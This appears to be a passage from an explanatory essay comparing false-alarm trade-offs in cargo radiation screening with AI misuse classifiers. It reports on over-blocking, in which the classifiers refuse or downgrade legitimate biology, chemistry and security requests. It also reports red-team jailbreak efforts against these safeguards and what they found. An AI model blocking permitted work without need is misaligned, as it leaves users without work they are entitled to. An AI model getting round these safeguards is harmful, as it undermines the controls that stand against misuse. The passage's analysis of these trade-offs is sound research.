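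A truck blocks some of the gamma rays coming up from the road, so the total count drops as it drives in. A weak source inside may raise the count only part of the way back to the empty-lane level, and a rule that compares the total with that level will miss it. The truck changes the ratio much less because it blocks both bands to a similar degree.

Geelhood and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule on readings from about 30,000 real vehicles. They set the thresholds so that both rules produced the same false-alarm rate, one that a port could manage. This required a threshold of 18.5 standard deviations above the background for the total-count rule and 4.5 for the energy-based rule. Chance fluctuations practically never reach 18.5 standard deviations. The total-count rule needed such a high threshold because of real radiation from harmless sources, chiefly cargo.

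They then added the calculated signal of a threat to some of the readings and checked how often each rule caught it.

| Strength of simulated threat | Total-count rule | Energy-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 extra counts a second | 23% | 100% |
| 1,000 extra counts a second | almost never | 91% |

So a monitor could detect far more with the same plastic panels, without stopping more traffic. But the team fixed the signal strength at the detector in advance, whatever the truck was carrying, so the result does not show how much uranium a monitor would find inside a full container. Part of the gain also came from accounting for the dip in the background, which the total-count rule in the test ignored.

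### The retuned monitors

American ports took more than ten years to make full use of this. Until 2014, technicians typically gave every monitor the same settings, which emphasized total radiation. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where Geelhood and Baciak's teams also worked, then developed Revised Operational Settings, which rely more on energy and differ from one monitor to the next. Its analysts studied each monitor and the cargo that went through it, and worked out what would happen under several possible settings. The customs agency picked one, and technicians installed it at the monitor's annual calibration.

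By January 2016 the new settings were in use at the 26 top seaports and 16 important land crossings. Alarms had fallen by an average of 78% at the seaports and 44% at the land crossings, for a total of more than 230,000 fewer alarms a year. The laboratory estimated that this saved over 57,000 hours, or about 15 minutes per alarm.

No one could have predicted this drop from shipping records. Changing a port's monitors doesn't change how many containers of ceramics and granite arrive, yet alarms at the average seaport fell by about 78 percent. Trade may have shifted a little in the meantime, but nothing suggests that imports of radioactive goods fell by three-quarters. An estimate of how often harmless items trigger alarms therefore goes out of date when either the mix of items or the detector changes.

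The laboratory did not explain why land crossings improved less. Medical patients may cause a larger share of the false alarms there. Geelhood and colleagues had warned that medical isotopes are hard to screen out with rules designed to find uranium and plutonium because, like those materials, they give off low-energy rays from a single point. They also noted that a car is more likely to set off a monitor because of a patient than because of its cargo. A better sensor can rule out only the look-alikes that differ from the threat in a property it measures.

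### The effect on detection

False alarms could also have fallen because the monitors had become less sensitive to everything. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said the monitors "now better detect radiological threats", but it published no detection rates from before or after the change. The claim is plausible because, in the 2003 simulation, an energy-based rule could detect much more at the same false-alarm rate. However, the simulation did not test the settings that ports eventually adopted.

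A port can use a better alarm rule to catch weaker sources at the same false-alarm rate, to stop fewer trucks at the same detection rate, or to do some of both. Geelhood and colleagues used the whole gain to improve detection. The ports clearly used much of theirs to reduce alarms, and without detection rates nobody outside the programme can tell how much, if at all, their detection improved.

There is also some doubt about the condition of the monitors. *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance of Radiation Portal* (2022), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the customs agency had not assessed its detector panels for deterioration since 2018. Some ports' written procedures also omitted routine checks that the monitors still respond to radiation. The auditors concluded that the department could not be sure its monitors were performing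 as required. The department accepted the recommendations but complained that the audit ignored work already under way, including research on more durable panels. A worn-out monitor may raise fewer alarms of every kind, so a low alarm rate is reassuring only if someone also tests the monitor with radioactive sources.

### The replacement monitors

Before retuning its old monitors, the government had tried to solve the problem with new equipment. In the 2000s it developed monitors, called advanced spectroscopic portals, that could measure the energy of gamma rays more finely. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009), which reported on their testing, found that to justify buying them, the department required a large cut in innocent alarms but only a marginal improvement in detecting certain nuclear materials. The plastic monitors, which Defense Daily's *National Lab Improves Performance of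 Radiation Portal Monitors* describes as "once on the chopping block", stayed in service.

According to GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016), the retuned monitors at some of the busiest ports still alarmed too often for officers to run them remotely and do other work between alarms. The department planned to replace 150 to 250 of the retuned monitors with improved commercial models by 2020. Its analysis suggested that the new models would produce up to 99% fewer nuisance alarms than the original monitors.

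*Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (GAO, 2022) reports that, according to customs officials, the new monitors had higher nuisance alarm rates in tests than the ones they were meant to replace. In February 2020 the customs agency and the office buying the monitors had formally agreed to accept a rate nearly double that of the existing fleet, and the buying office said that the new models met this requirement in October 2021. Ports had by then retuned the existing monitors, which made their rate harder to beat. If retuning had cut a seaport's alarms by 78%, doubling the retuned rate would still leave it at less than half the original, but far from a 99% reduction. Customs officials called the higher rate unacceptable and estimated that each new monitor would add 30 to 40 minutes of secondary scanning a day.

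Customs officials believed that the extra alarms were partly due to the specifications, which required the monitors to detect some threats the agency considered improbable. This is plausible, because a longer list of threats also brought in more look-alikes in Henderson's X-ray search. The buying office disputed a related claim that these requirements had delayed the programme, and pointed out that the customs agency had approved them.

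Meanwhile, the old monitors improved again. The Department of Energy and a university partner developed machine-learning software to tell threats from harmless radiation, and the customs agency added it to at least 60 monitors at seaports. Officials said that nuisance alarms at one of these ports fell tenfold. They hoped to use the software on the replacement monitors too, but its training on one sensor could not simply be transferred to another, even in the same lane with the same cargo. It would first have to be trained on traffic passing through the new monitors, and officials did not know how long that would take.

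The department later abandoned a planned second phase of purchases, which would have used a new design. It is still buying monitors under the first phase, and GAO reports that it is still trying to reduce their nuisance alarm rate.

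## What makes a false-alarm rate acceptable

The dispute over the replacement monitors showed that people can disagree about how many false alarms a port should accept. A count of look-alikes can predict how many false alarms officers will face. Whether that number is tolerable depends on how many staff the port has, how long each alarm takes to clear and how much harm a missed threat would do.

### The alarm budget

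A screen's *alarm budget* is the largest share of items it can flag before the delay, cost or lost use becomes unacceptable. If N items arrive every hour and staff can check K of them, the budget is at most K / N.

The acceptable alarm rate is lower than the rate inspectors can handle on average, because alarms come in bunches. Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006), in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, modelled a US port where cranes unload 90 containers an hour and a team of five people takes an hour, on average, to open and examine one. Three such teams can examine at most three containers an hour, or 3.3% of those unloaded. But if alarms arrived at random at that rate, the backlog would keep growing. To finish 95% of examinations within four hours of the alarm, the standard queueing formula shows that three teams can take only about two containers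 an hour, or 2.2% of those unloaded.

The port can raise its budget by hiring. The same formula gives the number of teams it would need at other flag rates.

| Share of containers opened | Containers opened per hour | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | 3 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 6 |
| 15% | 13.5 | 15 |

The three teams in the first row are busy 60% of the time, and the 15 teams in the last row are busy 90% of the time. A small inspection station therefore needs more spare capacity per alarm than a large one.

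### When a flag is worth its cost

Capacity limits how many items staff can check, but some checks may not be worth making even when staff are free. Let p be the probability that a particular item is a threat, M the harm that flagging it would prevent if it is one, and F the cost of flagging it if it is harmless. Flagging reduces the expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

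When M is much larger than F, the break-even probability is roughly F / M. Suppose opening a harmless container costs $1,000 in staff time and delay. Wein and colleagues cite an estimate that a nuclear explosion at a major US port would cause $1 trillion in damage. With these figures, it pays to open any container that has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of holding a bomb.

In the earlier example of 50,000 containers a day and one smuggled weapon a year, a container that set off an alarm had a one in 406,000 chance of holding the weapon. Opening it would cost $1,000 and prevent an average loss of about $2.5 million. Even a container the scanner had cleared had about a one in 179 million chance of holding the weapon, so officers following this rule would open all 18 million containers a year.

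The answer is more sensible if attempts are rarer. If an attempt occurred once every thousand years, opening a flagged container would prevent an average loss of about $2,500, and opening a cleared one would prevent less than $6, so officers should open only the flagged containers.

For a whole screen, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the condition becomes

d × b × M > f × (1 − b) × F

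The example screen produces 365,000 false alarms a year, which would cost $365 million. It catches 90% of weapons, so it pays for itself if smugglers try to bring one in at least once every 2,500 years or so. Nobody knows how often they try, but attempts would have to be extremely rare for a 2% false-positive rate to be too expensive by this test.

But the calculation probably overstates M, the harm that the check prevents, which may be much less than the harm the weapon could do. Smugglers who expect a search can choose another route, such as the fishing boats and private planes that Wein and colleagues mention. The money spent opening containers might also prevent more harm if it were spent elsewhere, such as on securing nuclear material before anyone steals it.

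### Where the 2 to 3% limit comes from

Henderson judged that ports could flag "at most a few percent" of containers, but the basis for the usual limit of 2% or 3% is hard to find.

Henderson cites two documents. One is the comments that the World Shipping Council, a trade group, sent to the US Transportation Security Administration about a cargo security programme. The other, *Technical Advice and Support for the Cargo Advanced Automated Radiography System* (Pincus, Chinn and colleagues, 2011), reports laboratory tests of whether depleted uranium can stand in for weapons material when engineers test scanners. It gives no limit on the share of containers flagged.

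The limit with the clearest origin is three false alarms per 100 scans, from the federal programme that Pincus and colleagues were advising. Bentley gives no reason for choosing three. The scanners had a separate "unknown" alarm for places where they could not determine whether heavy metal was present, and a port would have to deal with those containers too.

Wein and colleagues describe a similar number in customs practice in the mid-2000s, when targeting software flagged 2–3% of containers as suspicious based on their shipping documents. That was the share officers chose to examine, not the share a port could handle. The limit may have grown out of existing practice, but none of these sources derives it from a port's capacity or costs.

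### How congestion and money set a port's budget

Wein and colleagues attempted such a derivation. They treated inspection as a game in which the US government first chooses an inspection plan, and a terrorist who knows the plan then chooses how to ship a weapon. The terrorist can pick a long or short container, a certified or uncertified shipper, and the amount of shielding. They used a computer to search for the plan most likely to catch the weapon when the terrorist made the best choices, within limits on spending and delays.

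The delay limits were based on the time containers already spent waiting at ports. Containers typically waited about four hours in the yard after leaving a ship at a US port, so in the model, 95% had to get through testing within four hours. At foreign ports, containers arrived about six hours before loading, so 99% had to get through within six hours. The required percentage was higher there because a late container could miss its ship.

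A truck passes a radiation monitor in 5.5 seconds, a scan takes about three minutes, and opening a container takes about an hour. The team assumed that 5% of scanned containers would set off an alarm because of an unexpected object, and that another 10% would be too dense for the scanner to penetrate. Officers had to open the dense containers as well to catch a weapon hidden inside.

Under these assumptions, scanning every container and resolving every doubt would mean opening roughly 15% of them, five times the 3% limit. In the model, this could be done without exceeding the limits on delay. It would catch practically every weapon and cost $1.8 billion a year if officers did the testing at US ports, or $11 billion at foreign ports, where the work would be spread over more terminals and shifts. The usual limit of 2 to 3% is therefore partly a decision about how much to spend, since a port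 with enough inspection teams can keep traffic moving at a much higher flag rate.

Opening containers was the largest expense, costing about 70% more than scanning on average. Using high-energy X-rays on the dense containers cut the total cost by about half because officers had far fewer containers to open, even though each machine cost $1.2 million instead of $100,000.

The dollar figures are rough and 20 years old. Wein and colleagues left out the costs of installation, training and space, and advised considerable caution. Their 10% figure for impenetrable cargo was also an assumption, made for weaker scanners than the one at Rotterdam. In Henderson's images, only about 0.001% of pixels showed more material than the beam could penetrate. That is a share of the image area, not of containers, but it suggests that a port with such a scanner would have far fewer impenetrable containers to open.

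### When precision matters

A port can operate with extremely low precision because opening a container is routine, and officers can do it without believing the alarm. Low precision is a bigger problem when someone has to investigate each alarm to judge whether it is real.

Axelsson (2000) showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that software with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when it searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a network that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two break-ins. If a detector flags all 20 of those records and only one in 1,000 of the harmless ones, it still produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. A single security officer reading them would probably stop taking alarms seriously. To make even two-thirds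 of the alarms real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to one in 100,000.

Inspectors can also miss a threat that their equipment shows. Wein and colleagues describe a test in which an ABC News team shipped 15 pounds of depleted uranium inside a lead-lined steel pipe. The analyst who examined the scan missed the object, although it was plainly visible when people looked at the scan again. The reason may have been training rather than false alarms, because analysts at the time had mostly learned to find drugs and other ordinary contraband. But Wein and colleagues assumed in their model that analysts would notice any shielding that a scanner could show, so their estimated detection rates are probably too high.

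Automatic blocking avoids the problem of tired reviewers by shifting the burden of false alarms to users. An AI service that receives ten million harmless requests a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them would flag 10,000. If staff spent five minutes reviewing each one, the company would need about 100 full-time reviewers. Blocking the requests automatically would require no reviewers, but they would go unanswered.

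As with the containers, precision is a poor guide to whether that loss is acceptable. Harmless users care about how often the system interrupts their work and how bad each interruption is.

It also matters which users lose those answers. If the false alarms were spread evenly, they would affect one request in 1,000, and most people would hardly notice. If they all fell among 50,000 daily requests from biologists, those biologists would lose one answer in five. A company that sets an alarm budget only for its total traffic could therefore meet it while making the service much less useful to a small profession.

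Precision matters again if the company does something more serious than block a request. At a precision of 1%, a company that suspended the account behind every flagged request would suspend 99 innocent users for each guilty one.

### Adding a second check

A screen can raise many more first-stage alarms without overwhelming staff if a second check clears most of them. Wein and colleagues assumed that a scan could clear 85% of false alarms from radiation monitors, leaving officers to open containers for the other 15%. A port able to open 0.3% of its containers could then accept monitor alarms on 2%. The 85% figure was expert judgment, as the team knew of no data on it.

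If a screen acts only on items that both stages flag, its overall rates are

combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

combined detection rate = d₁ × d₂

where f₁ and d₁ are the first stage's rates and f₂ and d₂ are the second stage's rates *among items that the first stage flagged*. If the two stages make independent errors, these second-stage rates are the same as they would be on the whole stream. Suppose the first stage flags 2% of harmless items and 90% of threats, and the second, used alone, would flag 5% of harmless items and 95% of threats. With independent errors, the combined false-positive rate is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%, and the combined detection rate is 90% × 95%, or 85.5%. The second check removes 95% of the false alarms but also lets through a few threats that the first stage caught.

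Errors are often correlated, because whatever made a harmless item look suspicious to one test may also trigger the next. Suppose the second stage flags 60% of the harmless items that reach it, though it would flag only 5% of the whole stream. It would probably also do better on threats the first stage caught, which tend to be the obvious ones, so suppose it flags 98% of them.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
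|---|---|---|
| Combined false-positive rate | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Harmless items stopped, out of 50,000 a day | 50 | 600 |
| Combined detection rate | 85.5% | 88.2% |

Detection improves slightly, but 12 times as many false alarms get through. A designer who tested each stage separately and multiplied the results would badly underestimate the work of handling false alarms. For the same reason, a second pass through a radiation monitor clears most chance alarms but few nuisance alarms.

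A useful second check measures something the first check did not. An X-ray scan can show that a container that set off a radiation alarm is full of tiles. Two AI classifiers trained on the same rules and examples may react to the same words, but a check on who is asking would use information that isn't in the text.

Correlation instead lowers the combined false-alarm rate when an alarm from either test is enough to stop an item. Two tests that each flag 2% of harmless items will together flag 3.96% if their errors are independent, but only 2% if they flag exactly the same items. In Wein and colleagues' model, a container that failed either the neutron test or the gamma-ray test went on to further checks. The team assumed the tests were independent and noted that any overlap would mean fewer false alarms than calculated.

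### What an alarm costs

The cost of an alarm depends on the check that follows it. At a port, another pass through a monitor takes seconds and a scan takes minutes, but *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016), a review of scanning research, calls physical inspection "very slow and expensive". Wein and colleagues price a five-person team at $400,000 a year, which works out to about $200 per hour of work if the team is always busy, and more if it is sometimes idle. Delays can cost more than the labour, since a container ship waiting at a US port cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour.

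A second check is much less of a burden when a computer does it. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier could send a tenth of AI traffic to its second stage, a share that would overwhelm most ports if each item needed an hour of human work. The remaining burden comes from how the company handles the requests that the system finally flags. It can refuse to answer, have a less capable model answer, or send the exchange to a person for review.

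When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it redirected flagged requests to its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users whenever this happened. The company argued that an answer from Opus was much better for the user than a refusal. This fallback makes each false alarm less harmful to users, so a developer can accept more of them. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, including many harmless ones, because it wanted to release Fable quickly even if the safeguards were too broad.

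Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing lowers both F, the cost of flagging a harmless user, and M, the expected harm prevented by flagging an attacker. Suppose, as an invented example, that a refusal costs a harmless user $10 of lost work and blocking an attacker prevents $1 million of expected harm. Flagging is then worthwhile if the chance of misuse is above one in 100,000. If the weaker model recovers $8 of the user's work but gives the attacker a tenth of the help the stronger model would, F falls to $2 and M to $900,000. The threshold for flagging then drops to one in 450,000.

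The advantage of fallback shrinks if the weaker model is nearly as useful to an attacker as the stronger one, or nearly useless to the legitimate user. Some scientists who need the stronger model already have the second problem, and for them fallback is little better than refusal. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had rewritten its biology classifier to allow more requests, but that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. This left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional research in those fields or for drug development.

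Human review can handle ambiguous cases better, but it takes staff time and reduces users' privacy. Anthropic normally keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to investigate attacks and find false positives, but it exempts some customers. It says it logs every time a person looks at the data and deletes nearly all of it afterwards.

### Verified users and certified shippers

A company cannot tell a virologist from an attacker by the request alone if both ask exactly the same question. Verifying the virologist's identity and work lowers the probability of misuse. It also raises the expected harm from a false alarm, because the virologist's job depends on the answer. The company may then reasonably answer a request that it would block from a stranger.

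Customs agencies do something similar with shippers. The Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, a voluntary US programme, certifies companies that meet certain security standards, and the targeting software treats their containers as less suspicious. When Wein and colleagues studied the programme, it was essentially an "honor system", because the government lacked the resources to check companies' claims. The researchers assumed that a terrorist could become a driver for a certified company, or set up a shipping company and wait two years for certification. Annual turnover among short-haul truck drivers reached as high as 300%, and most trucking companies skipped security checks that could take three months.

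Wein and colleagues guessed that certification would stop 20% of attempts to smuggle a weapon in a certified shipper's container, and that inspectors would notice a tampered container seal 5% of the time. If officers tested only suspicious containers, these were the only obstacles, so the chance of catching the weapon was 1 − (0.80 × 0.95), or 24%. An uncertified shipper faced no certification check, but the targeting software had a 5% chance of picking out the container, so the chance of detection was at most 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or about 10%. The team called its estimates somewhat arbitrary but believed they were generous. It concluded that officers should test trusted containers too, and that testing 20–40% of them at random might be enough to deter an attack.

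AI companies' programmes for security professionals have stricter entry requirements. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access (Defense, Red Team and Specialized) and applies fewer blocking classifiers to approved users. Applicants describe their organisation and security work and attest to the security controls required for their level. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation seeking Specialized access.

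Approved users are still monitored. By default, the programme requires them to let Anthropic keep their data and to allow people to review automated safety flags, though some organisations are exempt from data retention. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how the company started with automated identity checks in February 2026 and later added higher levels for people willing to prove they work in cyber defence. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members must pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Those who do not comply return to standard access. The passkey protects against a stolen account, much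 as a container seal protects against someone slipping a weapon into a trusted company's cargo.

These programmes leave out many legitimate users. Anthropic limits independent researchers to the Defense level, and it may reject organisations whose main work is not defensive or that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Approved companies can apply to use the models in security services that their own staff carry out for customers. But as of October 2026, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that customers use themselves, such as vulnerability scanners, even from companies with full access for their own code.

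Biologists have had to wait longer. Anthropic promised in June 2026 that some researchers would get access within weeks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published later that year, said that the company had set up a biology programme with the US government and expected to open enrolment to scientists "soon". OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's normal safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Its less restricted service is for selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements, which excludes most independent scientists and probably many small laboratories. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* also make customers responsible for legal claims that result from misuse of their credentials, which gives small institutions another reason to hesitate.

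Verification also has a weakness that Wein and colleagues saw in certified shipping. An AI company checks an organisation, but an individual sends the request, and a dishonest employee could misuse the organisation's trusted status just as a dishonest truck driver could. In Anthropic's cyber programme, an approved organisation's administrators decide which employees get access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a similar arrangement for its subsidised research plan, in which a verified principal investigator can add other members of the laboratory. Neither company has published how often verified users attempt misuse, so outsiders cannot tell how much lower the risk from them is.

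## How often misuse classifiers flag AI traffic

AI companies have published little about verified users but have released some figures on how often their classifiers flag other users. Anthropic has released the most. Its figures range from 0.036% to 44% of traffic, depending on what it was screening for, where it set the threshold and what it counted.

### From written rules to a threshold

A misuse classifier learns from examples that a language model writes under rules for permitted and restricted content. Sharma and colleagues considered the rules for permitted content essential for limiting false alarms. A classifier trained only on chemical-weapons questions and small talk could learn to flag anything about chemistry. If the harmless examples include high-school chemistry, it has to learn to distinguish chemical-weapons questions from ordinary chemistry.

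The team made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the ones it had and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. It also added many harmless requests from contractors instead of real users. The developers chose the mix of harmful and harmless text in training, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of real requests with that score are harmful. Developers need a sample of ordinary conversations to find out how often each score occurs in real traffic.

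Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. In outline, the developers score every conversation, rank the scores and put the threshold just below the top 0.1%. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, 100 would score above the threshold, and the developers don't have to decide which of those are harmful.

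Cunningham and colleagues chose an alarm rate of 0.1% and set the classifier's threshold to match it, whereas Henderson started with a threshold for cargo and counted the containers above it. The 0.1% therefore doesn't, by itself, measure how many harmless conversations resemble requests for weapons. The evidence on look-alikes comes from how many attacks the classifier still catches at that rate. If look-alikes were common, keeping alarms to 0.1% would require a threshold so high that the classifier would miss many attacks.

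The 2025 system needed a more elaborate search because it had two thresholds, one for the request and one for the answer. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false positives. On WildChat conversations with several turns, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model's. On single-turn conversations, it could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

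### Anthropic's measurements

The first version of the system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its developers had prioritized resistance to attack above everything else. They then expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. With these changes, a classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the same service.

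The study's best-known figure, a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, is for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users and compared how many the system refused with and without the classifiers. It refused 19 more with them. Anthropic said when it announced the system that this increase was not statistically significant.

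Suppose the model alone refused 50 of 5,000 conversations (1%) and the guarded model refused 69. Two random samples of 5,000 from identical traffic would differ by at least 19 refusals about 8% of the time. The true increase could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.8 percentage points. A sample this size is enough to show that the classifiers did not refuse 5% of ordinary conversations, but it is too small to measure a rate of a few in a thousand precisely.

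An increase in refusals can also be smaller than the flag rate, because some flagged requests are ones the model would have refused anyway.

The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 needed much less compute. Its first stage screens every exchange using the internal activity that the model already produces as it writes, which adds almost no compute. When the first stage's score is high enough, a separate AI model also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The team tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one request in 2,000.

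The team called this a shadow deployment, which normally means a system scores live traffic without acting on the scores. If that is the case here, the 0.05% is the share of requests the system would have refused.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system (from 0.38% to 0.05%). Cunningham and colleagues made the same comparison and called the 0.38% a refusal rate, although it was an increase in refusals. But their own version of the earlier design flagged only 0.073% of production traffic.

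| System | Production traffic flagged | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for request and answer | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, both separate AI models | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages, the first reading internal activity | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system's flag rate was about a third lower than 0.073%, but higher than the rates of the two systems before it. Its main advantage was lower cost. These comparisons are rough because the four systems guarded several different Claude models and the rates come from each system's first week in use.

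The fivefold gap between 0.38% and 0.073% probably has several causes. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals across conversations, while the 0.073% is the share of requests flagged. The 2025 team allowed an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points on the longer WildChat conversations, while the later team aimed for 0.1%. The small sample could also explain some of the gap. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a stricter target.

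The table also shows that WildChat was a rough stand-in for real traffic. It gave about the right order of magnitude for the flag rate but overstated it by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8. The team had calibrated the first two systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and these systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. For the third system, the team had calibrated only the second stage to 0.1%, and the whole system flagged 0.036% of production traffic.

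### How many attacks the classifiers catch

Any classifier can meet an alarm budget by flagging almost nothing, so these rates mean little without a measure of how much misuse the classifier catches. The clearest such measure is for the 2025 chemical-weapons classifier. Anthropic generated 10,000 prompts that imitated known ways of getting around safeguards. They succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have got past the model.

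If we treat 0.38% as the false-positive rate of the same system, a flag raises the odds of an attack about 250-fold, compared with 45-fold in the cargo example. But the 95% was measured on a fixed list of attacks, and real attackers adapt. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to extract answers to eight chemical-weapons questions from a guarded model. Over about 3,700 hours, four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal method, a single strategy that worked across the questions. The version that refused 44% of ordinary traffic had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by 183 active testers.

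Cunningham and colleagues measured resistance by counting serious weaknesses. They defined these as attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Paid testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the earlier design and one in 198,000 attempts against the final system.

The final system may well be harder to beat, but finding only one weakness is thin evidence of that. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have expected to find 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The team also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between the two tests. The count reflects how much effort a determined person needs to find a dependable way through. It is not a detection rate, and a system could do well on it while missing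 many isolated harmful requests.

The team had another reason to expect the final system to miss fewer attacks. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, scores from the model's internal activity agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The two stages therefore tended to miss different attacks. All of these exchanges came from people trying to get harmful answers, so the result does not show whether the two stages also make different mistakes on harmless traffic, which would reduce false alarms.

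### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also screens in two stages. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that decides whether text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model determines which category of biological risk it belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. The first stage in Anthropic's system screens for signs of misuse rather than for a topic, so the two companies' first-stage rates would measure different things.

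OpenAI tested the topic filter on a sample that represented production traffic, with labels generated by software. The company set the threshold to catch at least 95% of the biology. The filter caught 96.0% of it, and 73.7% of what it passed on really was biology. From these two numbers we can work out how much traffic reaches the second stage. If s is the share of traffic about biology, then

share passed on = (0.960 × s) / 0.737 ≈ 1.3 × s

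If 2% of conversations were about biology, about 2.6% of all conversations would go on to the reasoning model. OpenAI's description of the test does not give the share of conversations about biology, so the actual share that would go on to the reasoning model is unknown.

OpenAI deliberately tested the reasoning model on hard cases, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline questions, which biologists labelled by hand. The model caught 83.8% of the content it should have blocked, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. That share would be different in real traffic, where hard cases are much rarer. OpenAI acknowledged that it had favoured catching dangerous exchanges and that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

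By September 2026 OpenAI had extended the system. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes topic filters for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity that run on all conversations. Several classifiers now do the filtering, and if any one of them flags a text, it goes to the second stage.

The same card includes newer test results from SecureBio. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. The share of dangerous requests that got through fell by about half, while the share of benign requests refused rose almost fivefold. These figures combine the classifiers' blocks with the model's own refusals.

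### What the companies keep private

OpenAI says its public account of the safeguards summarizes an internal report that contains details that might help attackers. Its descriptions of the monitors omit the share of real traffic they block. Keeping the exact rules and thresholds secret makes sense, since an attacker could use them to narrowly avoid being flagged. Secrecy is harder to justify for an overall flag rate, which Anthropic has published for several systems without obvious harm.

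Anthropic's disclosures are also incomplete. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for security reasons. Cunningham and colleagues did not say how many requests or users the 0.05% was based on, or how the flags were spread across subjects.

The available information on Google covers access, not flag rates. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google keeps the most cyber-capable configurations of its Gemini 3.8 Flash model behind a separate access tier, as Anthropic does with some of its own models. If security professionals move to a separate tier, general traffic loses some of its most suspicious-looking legitimate requests, and its flag rate can fall even though the classifier has not improved.

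### What counts as a false positive

The 0.05% counts every request the system flagged, though Anthropic described it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues reported no review separating the harmless requests from the rest.

Some of the flags may well be correct, because a few persistent people can produce a large share of them. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts by their paid testers, they included only testers who had more than 5% of their requests refused, because the others might not have been testing at all. That cut-off is a hundred times the 0.05% rate in ordinary traffic. If people with similar aims sent one in every 1,000 real requests and the system flagged 10% of those requests, they would account for a fifth of all flags.

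Two people reviewing the same flags could count different numbers of false positives if they define the term differently. When Anthropic explained its safety margin, the band of low-risk requests that it blocks out of caution, it defined false positives as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked". For its later Fable 5.1 model, it defined them as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Suppose a classifier flags 100 requests, of which 10 are attempts at misuse, 60 are harmless requests inside the safety margin and 30 are harmless requests outside it. The first definition gives 90 false positives and the second gives 30.

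The second definition helps engineers check whether the classifier follows its rules. It is less useful for measuring how much legitimate work the classifier blocks, because a company could widen its safety margin and block many more harmless requests without recording more false positives. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but that its classifiers would still block some benign uses.

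OpenAI's test of its reasoning model raises a similar problem. The biologists labelled responses by their content, and the restricted category included detailed help that could serve vaccine research as well as weapons. When the monitor blocked a vaccine researcher's request for such help, the test counted the decision as correct, although the request would be a benign look-alike for a screen meant to find people planning harm. The 64.7% figure therefore measures precision at recognising restricted content. Precision at recognising malicious users must be lower if any of the requests counted as correctly blocked had a legitimate purpose.

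### Requests, sessions and users

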